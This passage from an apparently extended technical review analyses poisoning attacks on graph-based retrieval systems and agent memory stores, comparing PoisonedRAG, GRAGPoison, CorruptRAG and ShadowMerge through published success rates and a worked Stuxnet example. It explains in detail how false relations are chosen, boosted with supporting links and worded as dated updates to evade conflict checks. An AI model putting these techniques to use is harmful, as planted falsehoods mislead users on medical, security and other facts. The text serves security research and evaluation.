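The software could extend the filter to descriptions by discarding every description that has an unapproved chunk among its sources, but it would also lose true statements. In the Stuxnet example, document D would cause the loss of the whole description of Stuxnet, including what came from A and B. An attacker could exploit this by mentioning every important entity once. Keeping the original descriptions separate, each with its own source, would avoid the problem but would put much more repetitive text in the prompt. The thesis instead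 recommends checking documents before indexing.

### Conflicting relations in an agent's memory

Merging creates similar problems in AI agents that store long-term memory as a graph built from conversations instead of documents. In *ShadowMerge*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied memories shared by several users. In their attack, a user with an ordinary account sends the agent one message. The memory system extracts a relation from the message, and the agent may later use that relation when it answers someone else.

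This kind of memory stores each fact as an entity, a relation type and a value. When the system merges facts, it maps different wordings of a relation onto a common type. The attack adds a false relation with the same entity and relation type as a true one but a conflicting value. One example is a medical question about whether nitric oxide is crucial to certain effects of the drug rosiglitazone. The stored relation supports yes, and the attacker's supports no. Merging attaches both to the nitric oxide entity, so a question about it can retrieve both, and the answering model has to choose between them.

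Luo and colleagues tested this mainly on Mem0, a widely used memory system, with medical questions, shopping tasks and simulated office tools. They followed the false relation through each step:

| Step | Average share of cases |
|---|---|
| The system recorded the false relation | 95.8% |
| It attached the relation to the intended entity | 95.8% |
| It retrieved the relation for the target question | 94.8% |
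| The agent gave the attacker's answer | 93.8% |

False relations were rarely lost after extraction. Once a false relation reached the prompt, the agent nearly always followed it, and it ranked first among the relations in 91.6 percent of those cases. A plain false statement sent as an ordinary message succeeded only 28.9 percent of the time, and a version of GRAGPoison adapted to agent memory succeeded 43.5 percent.

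The test conditions favoured the attacker, however. Each memory contained only one benign message about the target entity, whereas a company's documents might state an important fact a dozen times. The attacker's message also came after the benign one. The agent saw only relations from the graph and had no original text to compare them with. Adding up to 20 more background messages made little difference, but those messages did not concern the target entity.

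Luo and colleagues tested which parts of the attack mattered by weakening them one at a time on a smaller set of cases, where the full attack succeeded 91.3 percent of the time. Success fell to 54.0 percent when they used a generic contradiction instead of matching an existing relation. It fell almost as much when they chose a worse entity or worded the message less carefully.

Having a model paraphrase the finished message before storage did not help the defence, and the attack's average success rate stayed at 91.3 percent. A paraphrase keeps the entity, the relation and the false value, which are what the memory system extracts. This gives reason to doubt that GraphRAG's rewriting weakens a clearly stated falsehood by itself.

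The Mem0 experiment only partly applies to GraphRAG. Relations in Microsoft's GraphRAG have no types, so there is no type to match, and a competing relation gets its own edge anyway. Mem0 also gave the agent separate relations instead of one blended description. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the two Stuxnet edges than about the merged description of Stuxnet. An agent might react differently to a description that presents both claims as true.

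Luo and colleagues argue that the attack works because current memory systems leave conflicting values unresolved. They also tested it on Graphiti, another memory system, using ten of the office-tool cases. Graphiti recorded the false relation every time but attached it to the right entity in only 80 percent of cases. The attack succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for Mem0 on the same cases. Yet Graphiti does check for conflicts, using a model to compare a new fact with stored ones and list any that it contradicts. Finding a contradiction doesn't establish which fact is true, and a system that then prefers the newer one would help an attacker who writes last.

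## Why ordinary passage poisoning loses force in a graph

A false statement in the index can affect an answer only if the system retrieves it. In plain RAG, retrieval depends on how closely the chunk containing the statement resembles the question. A graph system also uses links between entities, and attacks built for plain RAG tend to work less well against it.

Researchers usually test this with PoisonedRAG, an attack that Wei Zou and colleagues published in 2024. Each passage follows the usual pattern, with a head that matches the search and a tail that supports the wrong answer. In the black-box form, the attacker knows nothing about the system's internals and uses the question itself as the head. A language model writes the tail, and the attacker usually makes five passages per question. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), a study of how poisoning varies with the subject of a corpus, reports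 that PoisonedRAG succeeds 90 percent of the time on standard question sets.

Five similar passages help an attacker against plain RAG because they can fill most of the search results. In a graph, if all five link the same two entities, merging combines those links into a single relation. The repetition raises that relation's weight, but according to Bertelsmann's walk-through of the code, Microsoft's local search does not use weight by default when it ranks relations.

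### How local search ranks entities and relations

When local search picks the entities most similar to the question, it ignores their degree, the number of links each one has.

The search then collects every relation that touches a selected entity. It puts relations between two selected entities first, sorted by combined degree, which is the sum of the two entities' degrees. Relations with only one selected entity follow. The search sorts these by how many selected entities the outside entity is linked to, and breaks ties by combined degree. It adds relations to the prompt in this order until the space runs out.

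Suppose the extractor has recorded the false claim that disk defragmentation mitigates Stuxnet. In a somewhat larger version of the Stuxnet graph, the degrees might be 7 for Stuxnet, 9 for DLL Injection, 5 for Behavior Prevention on Endpoint, 4 for API Monitoring and 1 for the new entity, Disk Defragmentation. Someone asks how to mitigate Stuxnet, and the search selects Stuxnet, DLL Injection and Behavior Prevention on Endpoint. It may or may not select Disk Defragmentation too. Leaving aside all other relations, the order would be:

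| Relation | Combined degree | Rank if Disk Defragmentation is not selected | Rank if it is selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet and DLL Injection | 7 + 9 = 16 | 1 | 1 |
| DLL Injection and Behavior Prevention on Endpoint | 9 + 5 = 14 | 2 | 2 |
| DLL Injection and API Monitoring | 9 + 4 = 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Disk Defragmentation and Stuxnet | 1 + 7 = 8 | 4 | 3 |

If the prompt has room for only two relations, it will contain just the true path from Stuxnet to its countermeasure. If it has room for three, it will also contain the false relation whenever the search selects Disk Defragmentation. The search is quite likely to select it, because a description based on a sentence about mitigating Stuxnet will closely resemble the question. A low degree moves the false relation down the list, but the relation may still fit in the prompt.

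Liang and colleagues attribute PoisonedRAG's weaker performance on GraphRAG partly to this ranking and partly to omissions during extraction. Some of their evidence supports the ranking explanation. Their own attack became much more successful when they gave the false entity a few extra links, while repeating the poisoned text made little difference.

But their graphs were so sparse that degree may often have mattered little. The geographical graph had 2,744 entities and 599 relations, so more than half of its entities had no relations. The search selected five entities per question, and there may have been few relations among them to displace a false one. The medical graph had the most relations per entity, yet PoisonedRAG's success fell least on the medical questions. Four question sets are too few to establish how much degree mattered.

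Chen and colleagues add that the poisoned text often forms small communities that are disconnected from the rest of the graph and rank low in retrieval. This can happen when the extractor fails to connect the false answer to the entity in the question. The disconnection doesn't occur in the disk defragmentation example, where the false relation connects directly to the main Stuxnet node.

### How much less often the attack succeeds

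Liang and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG against plain RAG, Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG on four sets of about 300 multi-hop questions each. They planted five passages of up to 30 tokens for each question and counted any wrong answer as a successful attack.

| Question set | Plain RAG | Microsoft GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (general knowledge) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |
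| Geographical | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medical | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |

The attack success rate was about 30 percentage points lower on Microsoft GraphRAG than on plain RAG for MuSiQue and the cyber-security set, but only 11 to 12 points lower for the other two sets. LightRAG resisted the attacks about as well as Microsoft's system, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on community summaries. However, more than half of the attacks on GraphRAG still succeeded on all four sets. With wrong answers to 58 percent of the targeted questions, GraphRAG is resistant only in comparison with plain RAG.

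Chen and colleagues found a larger gap in an independent test. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o judged that the answer supported the attacker's chosen claim. Averaged over three question sets, PoisonedRAG succeeded 79.8 percent of the time on plain RAG, 40.1 percent on GraphRAG's local search, 33.1 percent on LightRAG's local search, and 45.6 percent on HippoRAG 2, another graph-based system. Success rates were lower still on global search.

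The average for GraphRAG's local search combines very different results. The attack succeeded on 53.6 percent of the MuSiQue questions and 51.5 percent of those about fiction, but only 15.2 percent of those about cancer guidelines. Plain RAG gave the attacker's answer to 72.2 percent of the same cancer questions, so the planted claims were convincing when the model read them directly. Chen and colleagues do not explain why the graph reduced the attack's success so much more on this set.

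Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphRAG-LTM*, also found that several older attacks did much more damage to plain RAG than to a graph system on the same questions. Their main graph system, KG2RAG, finds ten chunks by similarity, uses the graph to add related evidence, and reranks the results with a separate model. They measured answer F1, a 0–100 score of how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. PoisonedRAG lowered KG2RAG's average F1 by 5.1 points with one language model and 7.0 with another.

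These losses look small partly because the scores were low before the attack. With the first model, LLaMA3-8B, the attack reduced F1 on MuSiQue from about 25 to 14, a loss of more than two fifths. On 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of multi-hop questions, it made almost no difference. F1 also doesn't distinguish the attacker's answer from other wrong answers.

Tang and colleagues then changed how the system selects evidence from the graph. Before this change, PoisonedRAG lowered KG2RAG's score on HotpotQA, a third multi-hop set, by about 4 points. The drop was 13.4 points when the system spread relevance along links between entities, and 15.8 when it chose passages through community reports. The protection depends heavily on the retrieval method. If degree were the main protection, one would expect spreading relevance along links to do well, because it should favour well-connected entities.

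Even with these two methods, the search found the correct supporting sentences almost as often as before the attack. The harm probably came from the model reading false text alongside the true evidence.

### What the success rates count

Liang and colleagues' untargeted rates include ordinary errors, and the paper does not give error rates on clean documents. Its reported "clean accuracy" of 100 percent means that the attack did not change the answers to questions it did not target, but those answers could still have been wrong.

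The choice of questions may have favoured GraphRAG. For the specialist sets, a language model wrote the questions from paths in GraphRAG's graph, so the graph always contained the facts needed for each answer. Plain RAG, which apparently retrieved only three chunks per question, had no such guarantee and may have made more mistakes on clean documents.

The earlier formula, $\text{ASR} = e + (1 - e)f$, shows how much this could matter. Suppose GraphRAG gets 10 percent of the medical questions wrong on clean documents. Its 58.9 percent attack success rate would then mean that the attack spoiled about 54 percent of its correct answers. If the attack spoiled the same share of plain RAG's correct answers, plain RAG would need a clean error rate of 33 percent to reach its 69.5 percent attack success rate. That is plausible for multi-hop questions, so the medical gap might not reflect any greater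 resistance in GraphRAG. By the same calculation, plain RAG would need a clean error rate of 37 percent on the geographical questions, 75 percent on MuSiQue and 93 percent on cyber-security. Ordinary errors could therefore explain the two small gaps but probably not the two large ones.

GraphRAG's ordinary errors also can't explain all of the successes against it. In a second test on the geographical questions, the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B wrote the poisoned text instead of GPT-4o, and the success rate was 34.7 percent instead of 59.3. The lower figure already includes ordinary errors, so they can't account for much more than a third of the answers, and at least about 25 of the 59.3 points must come from the attack.

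The paper's results for targeted attacks need checking because PoisonedRAG's four success rates (57.6, 59.3, 58.9 and 68.4 percent) are identical to those for untargeted attacks. Both sets of figures could be right only if every wrong answer was the one the attacker chose. The paper more likely reports the same results twice, though it does not say so. It is unclear which of the two scoring rules produced them, so they can't serve as separate evidence about targeted attacks.

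The number of questions is also uncertain. All three cyber-security rates match whole numbers of questions out of 38 (37, 26 and 24), and the medical rates match whole numbers out of 95. This may be a coincidence, but if Liang and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG on sets that small, chance alone could explain the medical gap, though not the cyber-security one.

Chen and colleagues' study avoids the main scoring problem by also reporting a success rate for only the questions the system had answered correctly before the attack. On those questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 78.3 percent of the time with plain RAG and 31.5 percent with GraphRAG's local search, a slightly wider gap than in the ordinary success rate. This is the best evidence that the graph system actually resisted the attack, although it comes from nano-GraphRAG, the simplified implementation.

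According to *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), recent poisoning benchmarks report success and usefulness as aggregate rates, which don't show which answers changed or how. The measured effect of an attack also depends heavily on how success is defined. He's thesis reports tests on LightRAG with five PoisonedRAG-style passages planted for each of the 150 test questions. About 24 percent of the answers met the thesis's strict definition of success, but about 61 percent lacked the correct value.

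### Original chunks as a second route

By default, local search fills half of its context with original text chunks, and Liang and colleagues kept that setting. These chunks give a planted passage another way to reach the model. A PoisonedRAG passage contains the question, so it usually names the entity that the search will select first. If the extractor records that mention, the passage's chunk becomes a candidate for the prompt.

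The software sorts these chunks by how similar their entities are to the question, and then by how many of the selected entities' relations they contain. A short passage with one false relation would rank below a page that describes Stuxnet in detail. The default context has room for about five chunks of 1,200 tokens, so the planted chunk might drop out if the corpus covers the subject well. It is more likely to stay in if the subject is obscure and has only two or three chunks. Liang and colleagues do not report how often planted chunks reached the model, or what happened without any chunks in the prompt, so their results can't separate the effect of the graph from that of the chunks.

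In He's experiment, which ran LightRAG in a mode that combines graph and chunk search, every answer cited the planted passage when there was one per question. Increasing the number from one to five raised the strict success rate from about 13 to 24 percent. The planted passages' share of the cited references rose from about 22 to 42 percent, even though the number of genuine references also grew. Merging may reduce five copies of a claim to one relation in the graph, but the chunks remain separate, so repetition still helps the attack.

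He also ran the attack with the graph switched off, so that LightRAG retrieved chunks by similarity alone, and the system did considerably better. It correctly answered 53 of the 75 targeted questions in one half of the benchmark, or 71 percent, compared with 65 of the 71 it answered on the clean index. With the graph switched on, 60 percent of the answers to the same 75 questions lacked the correct value, so at most 40 percent were right.

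He does not conclude that the graph made the attack stronger, because each question was asked only once without the graph and three times with it, and the experiment was not designed to compare the two modes. But the difference is large, and it goes against the idea that adding a graph is enough to protect a system from passage poisoning.

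## Attacks on relations that many questions share

GRAGPoison, which Liang and colleagues designed for graph systems, plants false relations that several questions depend on, whereas PoisonedRAG needs separate passages for every question it targets. For example, the questions of how to mitigate Stuxnet and how to detect it both depend on which technique the worm uses. If the graph gives the wrong technique, both answers are likely to be wrong.

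Liang and colleagues argue that the graph weakens ordinary passage poisoning but also makes this attack possible. Their experiments support the argument, but other researchers have found a much smaller advantage over passage poisoning, or none.

### Inferring the relations behind the questions

The attacker has a list of target questions but cannot see the documents or the graph. The attacker therefore uses a language model to break each question into steps and guess which entities and relations the answer depends on. For the question about mitigating Stuxnet, the steps would be to find a technique that Stuxnet uses and then a defence that mitigates it. The attacker then uses the model to find relations that recur across the questions, even where the wording differs.

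When Liang and colleagues replaced these guesses with the actual path in the graph for each question, the attack's success rate rose by only 2 to 8 percentage points.

However, the test made guessing easier than usual. Most of the questions followed a path of two relations, and the prompt for the attacker's model described this pattern, whereas real users ask many kinds of questions. The attacker's model also fills in the missing entity from what it learned in training, which would not help much with a company's private files.

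### Choosing a few relations that cover many questions

To inject less text, the attacker looks for the smallest set of relations that includes at least one from every question. This is the set cover problem. Finding the smallest set can take too long when there are many questions, so GRAGPoison uses a greedy method that repeatedly picks the relation that occurs in the most questions not yet covered.

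Here are five questions about the Stuxnet graph and the three relations they depend on:

| Question | Stuxnet → DLL Injection | DLL Injection → Behavior Prevention on Endpoint | DLL Injection → API Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How can one mitigate Stuxnet? | yes | yes | |
| 2. How can one detect Stuxnet? | yes | | yes |
| 3. What does Stuxnet's technique force a process to load? | yes | | |
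| 4. Which tools block or detect Stuxnet's technique? | yes | yes | yes |
| 5. What does the tool that detects DLL Injection record? | | | yes |
| **Questions covered** | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The method first picks the relation between Stuxnet and DLL Injection, which covers questions 1 to 4 and leaves only question 5. The relation to API Monitoring occurs in three questions, but two are already covered, so it now counts for one. The relation to Behavior Prevention on Endpoint counts for none. The method picks the relation to API Monitoring and stops, having covered five questions with two relations, or 2.5 questions per relation.

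The greedy method doesn't always find the smallest group of relations. For $n$ questions, it can choose up to about $1 + \ln n$ times as many as the smallest group contains, although it usually does much better. In Liang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o as the attacker's model, each attacked relation covered between 2.3 and 3.4 questions on average.

Relying on so few relations is also risky for the attacker. If the extractor misses the false relation about Stuxnet's technique, the attack fails on questions 1 and 3, because neither depends on the relation to API Monitoring.

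### Adding a competing relation

For each chosen relation, the attacker writes text that states a competing one, such as the false claim that Stuxnet uses Process Hollowing. The competing relation swaps one entity for another of the same type.

The system must retrieve the new entity for every question that depends on the original relation. If $X_r$ is the set of questions that depend on relation $r$, the ideal text $d_r^*$ would have the highest total similarity to all of them:

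$$d_r^* = \arg\max_{d} \sum_{x \in X_r} \text{sim}(\text{emb}(x), \text{emb}(d))$$

Here $\text{emb}$ is a text's embedding, and $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two embeddings are. GRAGPoison keeps the wording of the true relation and changes only the entity at the end. Questions about Stuxnet's technique already resemble a sentence about that technique, so the false version is nearly as similar to them as the true one. Copying all the questions into the text would also give a high total similarity, but it would make the text long and conspicuous.

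The replacement also has to be believable. When Liang and colleagues left out the step that looks for an entity with similar attributes, the success rate fell by 5.2 points on average. The text presents the false relation as a recent change, so it doesn't simply contradict the true one.

A single false edge can change several answers because each answer uses it as an intermediate step. Once the answering model follows the false edge from Stuxnet to Process Hollowing, it looks for ways to mitigate or detect Process Hollowing. The true relations between DLL Injection and its countermeasures are still in the graph, but they no longer seem relevant to the question. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a false relation made Los Angeles the most populous city in the United States. When asked about the main structures of the most populous city, the system described Los Angeles instead of New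 York.

The false path must also lead to a different answer than the true path. If Behavior Prevention on Endpoint mitigated Process Hollowing as well, the system would answer the mitigation question correctly even though it followed the false path.

### Adding supporting relations

A newly planted entity has few links, and its relation may rank too low to reach the prompt, so GRAGPoison adds supporting relations. By default, it picks five more entities for each competing relation and links each to both the false entity and the entity where the relation starts. For example, if the competing relation runs from Stuxnet to Process Hollowing, the planted text might link both to Process Creation, a way to detect Process Hollowing.

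In the larger version of the Stuxnet graph, the original degrees were 7 for Stuxnet, 9 for DLL Injection, 5 for Behavior Prevention on Endpoint and 4 for API Monitoring. Suppose local search selects these four entities and Process Hollowing. The combined degrees would then be:

| Relation | No supporting entities | Three supporting entities |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet and DLL Injection | 8 + 9 = 17 | 11 + 9 = 20 |
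| DLL Injection and Behavior Prevention on Endpoint | 9 + 5 = 14 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| DLL Injection and API Monitoring | 9 + 4 = 13 | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| Stuxnet and Process Hollowing (false) | 8 + 1 = 9 | 11 + 4 = 15 |

The false relation moves from last place to second. It stays below the true relation between Stuxnet and DLL Injection because Stuxnet's extra links raise the combined degree of both relations. But it now ranks above the relations that lead to the real countermeasures.

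The supporting entities can also displace real entities from the search results. Liang and colleagues let local search select only five entities per question. If it selected two supporting entities instead of Behavior Prevention on Endpoint and API Monitoring, the relations to these real countermeasures would rank below every relation between two selected entities. Entities and relations had only about 1,200 of the context's 3,000 tokens, with the rest reserved for chunks and community reports. The context might therefore include the fact that Stuxnet uses DLL Injection but not how to mitigate it.

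Supporting relations also affect which community reports local search includes. It gives priority to communities that contain many of the selected entities. Stuxnet, Process Hollowing and the supporting entities have many links to each other, so the clustering algorithm will tend to put them in the same community. Local search will then include that community's report when a question matches several of them.

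Liang and colleagues report that adding three supporting relations, rather than none, raised the success rate by 40 to 60 percent, apparently meaning percentage points. The gains levelled off at about five relations, and using ten added only one point. Writing three differently worded texts for the competing relation instead of one also helped, but more than three made little difference. These tests used the version in which the attacker knows the paths in the graph.

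If the gains are in percentage points, a competing relation without supporting relations would have succeeded in roughly 20 to 60 percent of cases, no better than PoisonedRAG did on the same question sets. The supporting relations therefore seem to account for much of the attack's success.

Liang and colleagues attribute the gain to higher degrees and better community ranking, but a simpler possible explanation is that supporting relations often contain a wrong answer to the question. The text about Process Creation, for example, gives the model a way to detect Process Hollowing and also mentions Stuxnet. Without that text, the false path would not reach an answer, and the model might return to the complete path through DLL Injection. The experiment did not separate the two effects, but adding the same number of links to entities that could not answer any of the questions could do so.

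### Results in the original study

Liang and colleagues compared GRAGPoison with PoisonedRAG on Microsoft GraphRAG. They counted any wrong answer as a success and used GPT-4o to write the poisoned text for both attacks.

| Question set | PoisonedRAG | GRAGPoison | Questions per attacked relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 57.6% | 89.2% | 3.4 |
| Geographical | 59.3% | 76.1% | 3.4 |
| Medical | 58.9% | 75.8% | 3.2 |
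| Cyber-security | 68.4% | 96.4% | 2.3 |

GRAGPoison led by 17 to 32 points. Ordinary errors matter less here than in the comparison between plain RAG and GraphRAG, because both attacks targeted the same system and questions.

As a second, more direct measure, Liang and colleagues counted how often the false relation appeared in the system's reasoning. It appeared for 91.9 percent of the MuSiQue questions and 96.4 percent of the cyber-security questions. An unpoisoned system would rarely state the attacker's false relation by chance, so the planted relations clearly reached the answers.

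A false relation can appear in an answer without replacing the truth. In one published example, a patient's symptoms suggested polycystic ovary syndrome. The attack linked a symptom to Cushing's syndrome instead, and the system's answer covered treatments for both conditions. On the medical questions, the false relation appeared in 82.3 percent of answers, but only 75.8 percent of answers counted as wrong.

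The attack doesn't need community summaries. It worked about as well on LightRAG, which doesn't use them, succeeding 77 to 95 percent of the time. It also succeeded on 87.8 percent of 130 questions that required three relations instead of two.

The attack's success rate fell only slightly as the corpus grew. When Liang and colleagues rebuilt the MuSiQue graph from a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the documents, the success rates were 92.5, 91.4, 89.6 and 89.2 percent. But even the full graph had only 1,876 entities and 823 relations, and the podcast transcripts that Edge and colleagues indexed produced 25 times as many relations. In a large corpus, many more documents might repeat the true fact, and Liang and colleagues did not test the attack under those conditions.

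Both attacks left the answers to randomly chosen untargeted questions unchanged. This makes GRAGPoison harder to notice, because the system seems to work normally on other subjects.

### How much text the attack saves

In Liang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, GRAGPoison used 16 to 32 percent less poisoned text than PoisonedRAG, which does not support the 68 percent reduction they claim in their introduction. The largest reduction was on the geographical set, where GRAGPoison used 104.7 tokens per question, 68 percent of PoisonedRAG's 154.2. On the other three sets, the reduction was 16 to 19 percent.

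The savings were larger when the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B wrote the text, with GRAGPoison using as little as 42 percent as much as PoisonedRAG. But GRAGPoison was less successful with Llama than with GPT-4o on three of the four sets, partly because Llama made more mistakes inferring the relations.

On MuSiQue, GRAGPoison injects only somewhat fewer tokens per question than PoisonedRAG, although each relation it attacks covers several questions. It uses eight texts per relation, three for the competing relation and five for the supporting ones, while PoisonedRAG uses five per question. At 3.4 questions per relation, this comes to 2.4 texts per question, less than half of PoisonedRAG's number. But the token counts imply that GRAGPoison's texts were longer, averaging about 52 tokens each compared with 30 for PoisonedRAG, which offset most of the reduction in the number of texts.

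The advantage shrinks further when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. GRAGPoison then links the false entity to the chosen answer for each question, so the questions can share less of the text. It needed 12 to 13 percent more text than PoisonedRAG on MuSiQue and the geographical set, and 5 to 7 percent less on the other two. The reported success rates were 74 to 95 percent.

### Tests that found a smaller advantage or none

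In *Hop-Decayed Influence*, Park, Le and Cooper (2026) compared both attacks with their own method, which edits the finished index instead of adding documents. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of two multi-hop sets and counted an attack as successful if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

| System and question set | PoisonedRAG | GRAGPoison |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, HotpotQA | 80.7% | 85.6% |
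| Microsoft GraphRAG, 2WikiMultihopQA | 80.4% | 88.7% |
| HippoRAG 2, HotpotQA | 81.5% | 86.3% |
| HippoRAG 2, 2WikiMultihopQA | 85.9% | 87.2% |

GRAGPoison outperformed PoisonedRAG in every comparison, but only by 1 to 8 percentage points, and the smallest gap could easily be chance. GRAGPoison's success rates resemble those in the original study. The main difference is that PoisonedRAG did far better than the 58 to 68 percent that Liang and colleagues measured. If ordinary passage poisoning already succeeds four times out of five against a graph system, an attack on shared relations has little room to do better.

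Chen and colleagues added another passage attack, CorruptRAG, to the comparison. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* because PoisonedRAG depends on having more poisoned texts than correct ones among the search results, and planting that many can take a lot of effort and be easy to detect. CorruptRAG plants only one text per question. The text begins with the question, calls the correct answer outdated and presents the attacker's answer as the latest information. In a second version, a language model rewrites this text as a coherent statement, which is meant to affect related questions too.

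CorruptRAG therefore resembles GRAGPoison in claiming that the facts have changed, but it doesn't look for shared relations. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that supported the attacker's chosen claim. These are the averages over their three question sets:

| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GRAGPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% | 49.1% |
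| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 46.9% |

GRAGPoison only matched CorruptRAG on GraphRAG and did worse on the other two systems. On GraphRAG's global search, it did no better than PoisonedRAG.

The results for MuSiQue help reconcile this with the original study. On GraphRAG's local search, GRAGPoison succeeded 80.2 percent of the time and PoisonedRAG 53.6 percent, a gap of 27 points, compared with the 32 points Liang and colleagues had found. GRAGPoison's lead over PoisonedRAG on MuSiQue thus seems real, but CorruptRAG, a passage attack, did nearly as well as GRAGPoison, at 79.7 percent.

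Chen and colleagues may have underestimated GRAGPoison. They rebuilt it from its paper's description and planted one poisoned text per target, whereas the original used eight texts per relation. If that left out some of the supporting relations, the attack would have lost one of its most effective parts. They also allowed CorruptRAG up to 100 words per text, more than usual, because the questions in two of the sets were long.

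### An equal number of passages

He tested the question most directly, using the same LightRAG system for building regulations, 150 target questions and scoring for both attacks. Each attack could plant up to five passages per target. He adapted GRAGPoison's steps by finding an entity that also appears in another part of the regulations and attaching a competing relation to it. An attack succeeded on a target if the answer contained the attacker's value and not the correct one in at least two of three attempts.

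Before running the attacks, He predicted that the attack on shared relations would do better than passage poisoning. The relation attack succeeded on 22 targets, while passage poisoning succeeded on 33. Only passage poisoning worked on 20 of the targets, and only the relation attack worked on 9.

If the two attacks were equally effective, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, so the result doesn't prove that passage poisoning is better. But it is very hard to reconcile with the 15-to-32-point lead that Liang and colleagues found for GRAGPoison on LightRAG.

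He also ruled out some simple explanations for passage poisoning's lead over the relation attack. He could not build the relation attack for seven targets and counted these as failures, but passage poisoning still led by 31 to 22 without them. Nearly every answer to a question under the relation attack cited at least one planted passage, so retrieval was not the problem. Passage poisoning also led under looser scoring. When any answer without the correct value counted as a success, it succeeded in 60 to 62 percent of answers and the relation attack in 50 to 52 percent.

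### Why the results differ

He's version of GRAGPoison left out the claim that the false relation is more recent and instead argued about where a rule applies, in order to compare the two routes into the system using the same story. This probably weakened the attack considerably, since removing the dates lowered GRAGPoison's results by 18.3 points on average in the original study. But it would still have led PoisonedRAG by about 9 points on average, down from about 27, so the missing dates may not explain the whole difference. The strength of CorruptRAG also suggests that claims of recency matter more than shared relations, although CorruptRAG differs from PoisonedRAG in other ways.

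The type of question may matter too. GRAGPoison works best when the false relation lies in the middle of a chain and leads the model to a different ending. Most of He's questions asked for a single value, such as the minimum width of a stair, and such questions may have no middle step to attack. The planted passage must then compete with the sentence that states the correct value, much as in ordinary passage poisoning.

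Chen and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. GRAGPoison's lead over PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG's local search was much larger on MuSiQue than on the questions about fiction, where it was less than one point. But Park and colleagues found a small lead even though they also used multi-hop questions. Chains of facts may help GRAGPoison, but they do not guarantee a large advantage.

Context size could also have made a difference. Supporting relations help a false relation compete for limited space in the prompt. Liang and colleagues allowed only 3,000 tokens of context in Microsoft GraphRAG, while the LightRAG system in He's study allowed 30,000. The larger context can fit the false relation, the true one and the original text, so ranking higher matters less. Neither study varied the context size to test this.

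LightRAG is probably not the cause, because GRAGPoison worked well on it in the original study. But Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to answer the questions, while He used a more recent DeepSeek model. A newer model might be less likely to apply a rule about a different situation. That could weaken He's version of the relation attack more than it weakens passages that simply state a wrong value, but no experiment has compared the two attacks across both models.

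Finally, both attacks could poison 143 of He's targets, but only 60 of these shared an attacked entity with another target poisoned in the same run. Passage poisoning succeeded on 11 of these 60 and the relation attack on 9. Among the other 83, passage poisoning succeeded on 20 and the relation attack on 13. The gap between the attacks' success rates was about 5 percentage points smaller where targets shared an entity, as one would expect if sharing helps the relation attack. But the 95 percent confidence interval for this difference runs from −9 to 19, so it could be due to chance.

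The relation attack came out ahead by 11 to 9 on a smaller group of 39 targets, which He had chosen in advance. These targets were related by the provisions they concerned rather than by the entity under attack, so the result provides little evidence about whether shared relations help.

### What remains of the original claim

The best-supported part of Liang and colleagues' claim is that one false relation can spoil several answers. The planted relations appeared in most of the affected answers, and each attacked relation covered two to three questions on average. The later comparisons by Chen and colleagues and by He do not contradict this, because they gave each target its own poisoned text and so measured how often the attacks worked, not how far one false relation could spread.

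Attacks on relations do not, in general, work better against graph systems than attacks on passages. GRAGPoison beats PoisonedRAG clearly on some multi-hop questions and narrowly on others, but it has no consistent advantage over a passage attack whose text also claims to be up to date. He's result suggests that GRAGPoison can even do worse without that claim.

Whether GRAGPoison saves text depends on which attack it is compared with. It uses eight texts per relation, which came to between 2.4 and 3.5 texts per question in the original experiments, while CorruptRAG needs only one per question. GRAGPoison would therefore use fewer texts than CorruptRAG only if each relation covered more than eight questions. Such relations may exist in practice. For example, dozens of questions about safety, prices and delivery might depend on one fact in a company's files about which supplier makes a component.

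A false relation could also affect questions that the attacker never thought of. Liang and colleagues found no effect on random untargeted questions, but most of those probably didn't depend on an attacked relation. A better test would withhold from the attacker some questions that share the relation, then check whether their answers change too. If they do, counting only the targeted questions underestimates the damage.

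## False claims presented as later updates

GRAGPoison's success depends largely on how it words the false relation. In the Stuxnet example, the injected text says that the worm once used DLL Injection but switched to Process Hollowing in March 2024. A model can accept this claim without treating the documents that mention DLL Injection as unreliable, because they would only be out of date.

*TOKI* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, defines two facts as contradictory if they have the same subject and relation but different values, and the periods in which they hold overlap. In its example, Alice's record lists penicillin as her medication from March, and an entry made in April lists amoxicillin. The entries conflict because the first has no end date. A false update avoids this conflict if it also states that the old fact is no longer true.

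### How a claimed change enters the graph

The wording of the planted document D decides which relations it affects:

| Statement in document D | Effect on Stuxnet → DLL Injection | Effect on Stuxnet → Process Hollowing |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet does not use DLL Injection | Adds a denial | None |
| Stuxnet uses Process Hollowing | None | Adds the false relation |
| Stuxnet switched from one to the other in March 2024 | Adds a statement that the relation has ended | Adds the false relation, with a date |

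The claimed change affects both relations without contradicting either. When the model condenses the descriptions of the true relation, it can keep all the information by writing that Stuxnet used DLL Injection until March 2024. Documents A and B are undated, so they don't rule this out. The answering model may then receive the true relation in the past tense and the false one in the present. Published success rates don't measure how often the merged descriptions use these tenses, or how often the answering model infers the order itself.

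Only the wording of the text shows which claim is later. According to *NuggetIndex* (2026), GraphRAG gives the answering model no separate signals about when a fact held or whether sources conflict. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) describes how this affects even honest documents, since facts from different periods seem inconsistent once a system stores them in one graph without dates. A forged update that includes a date therefore doesn't look like a contradiction, even though a genuine update without one can.

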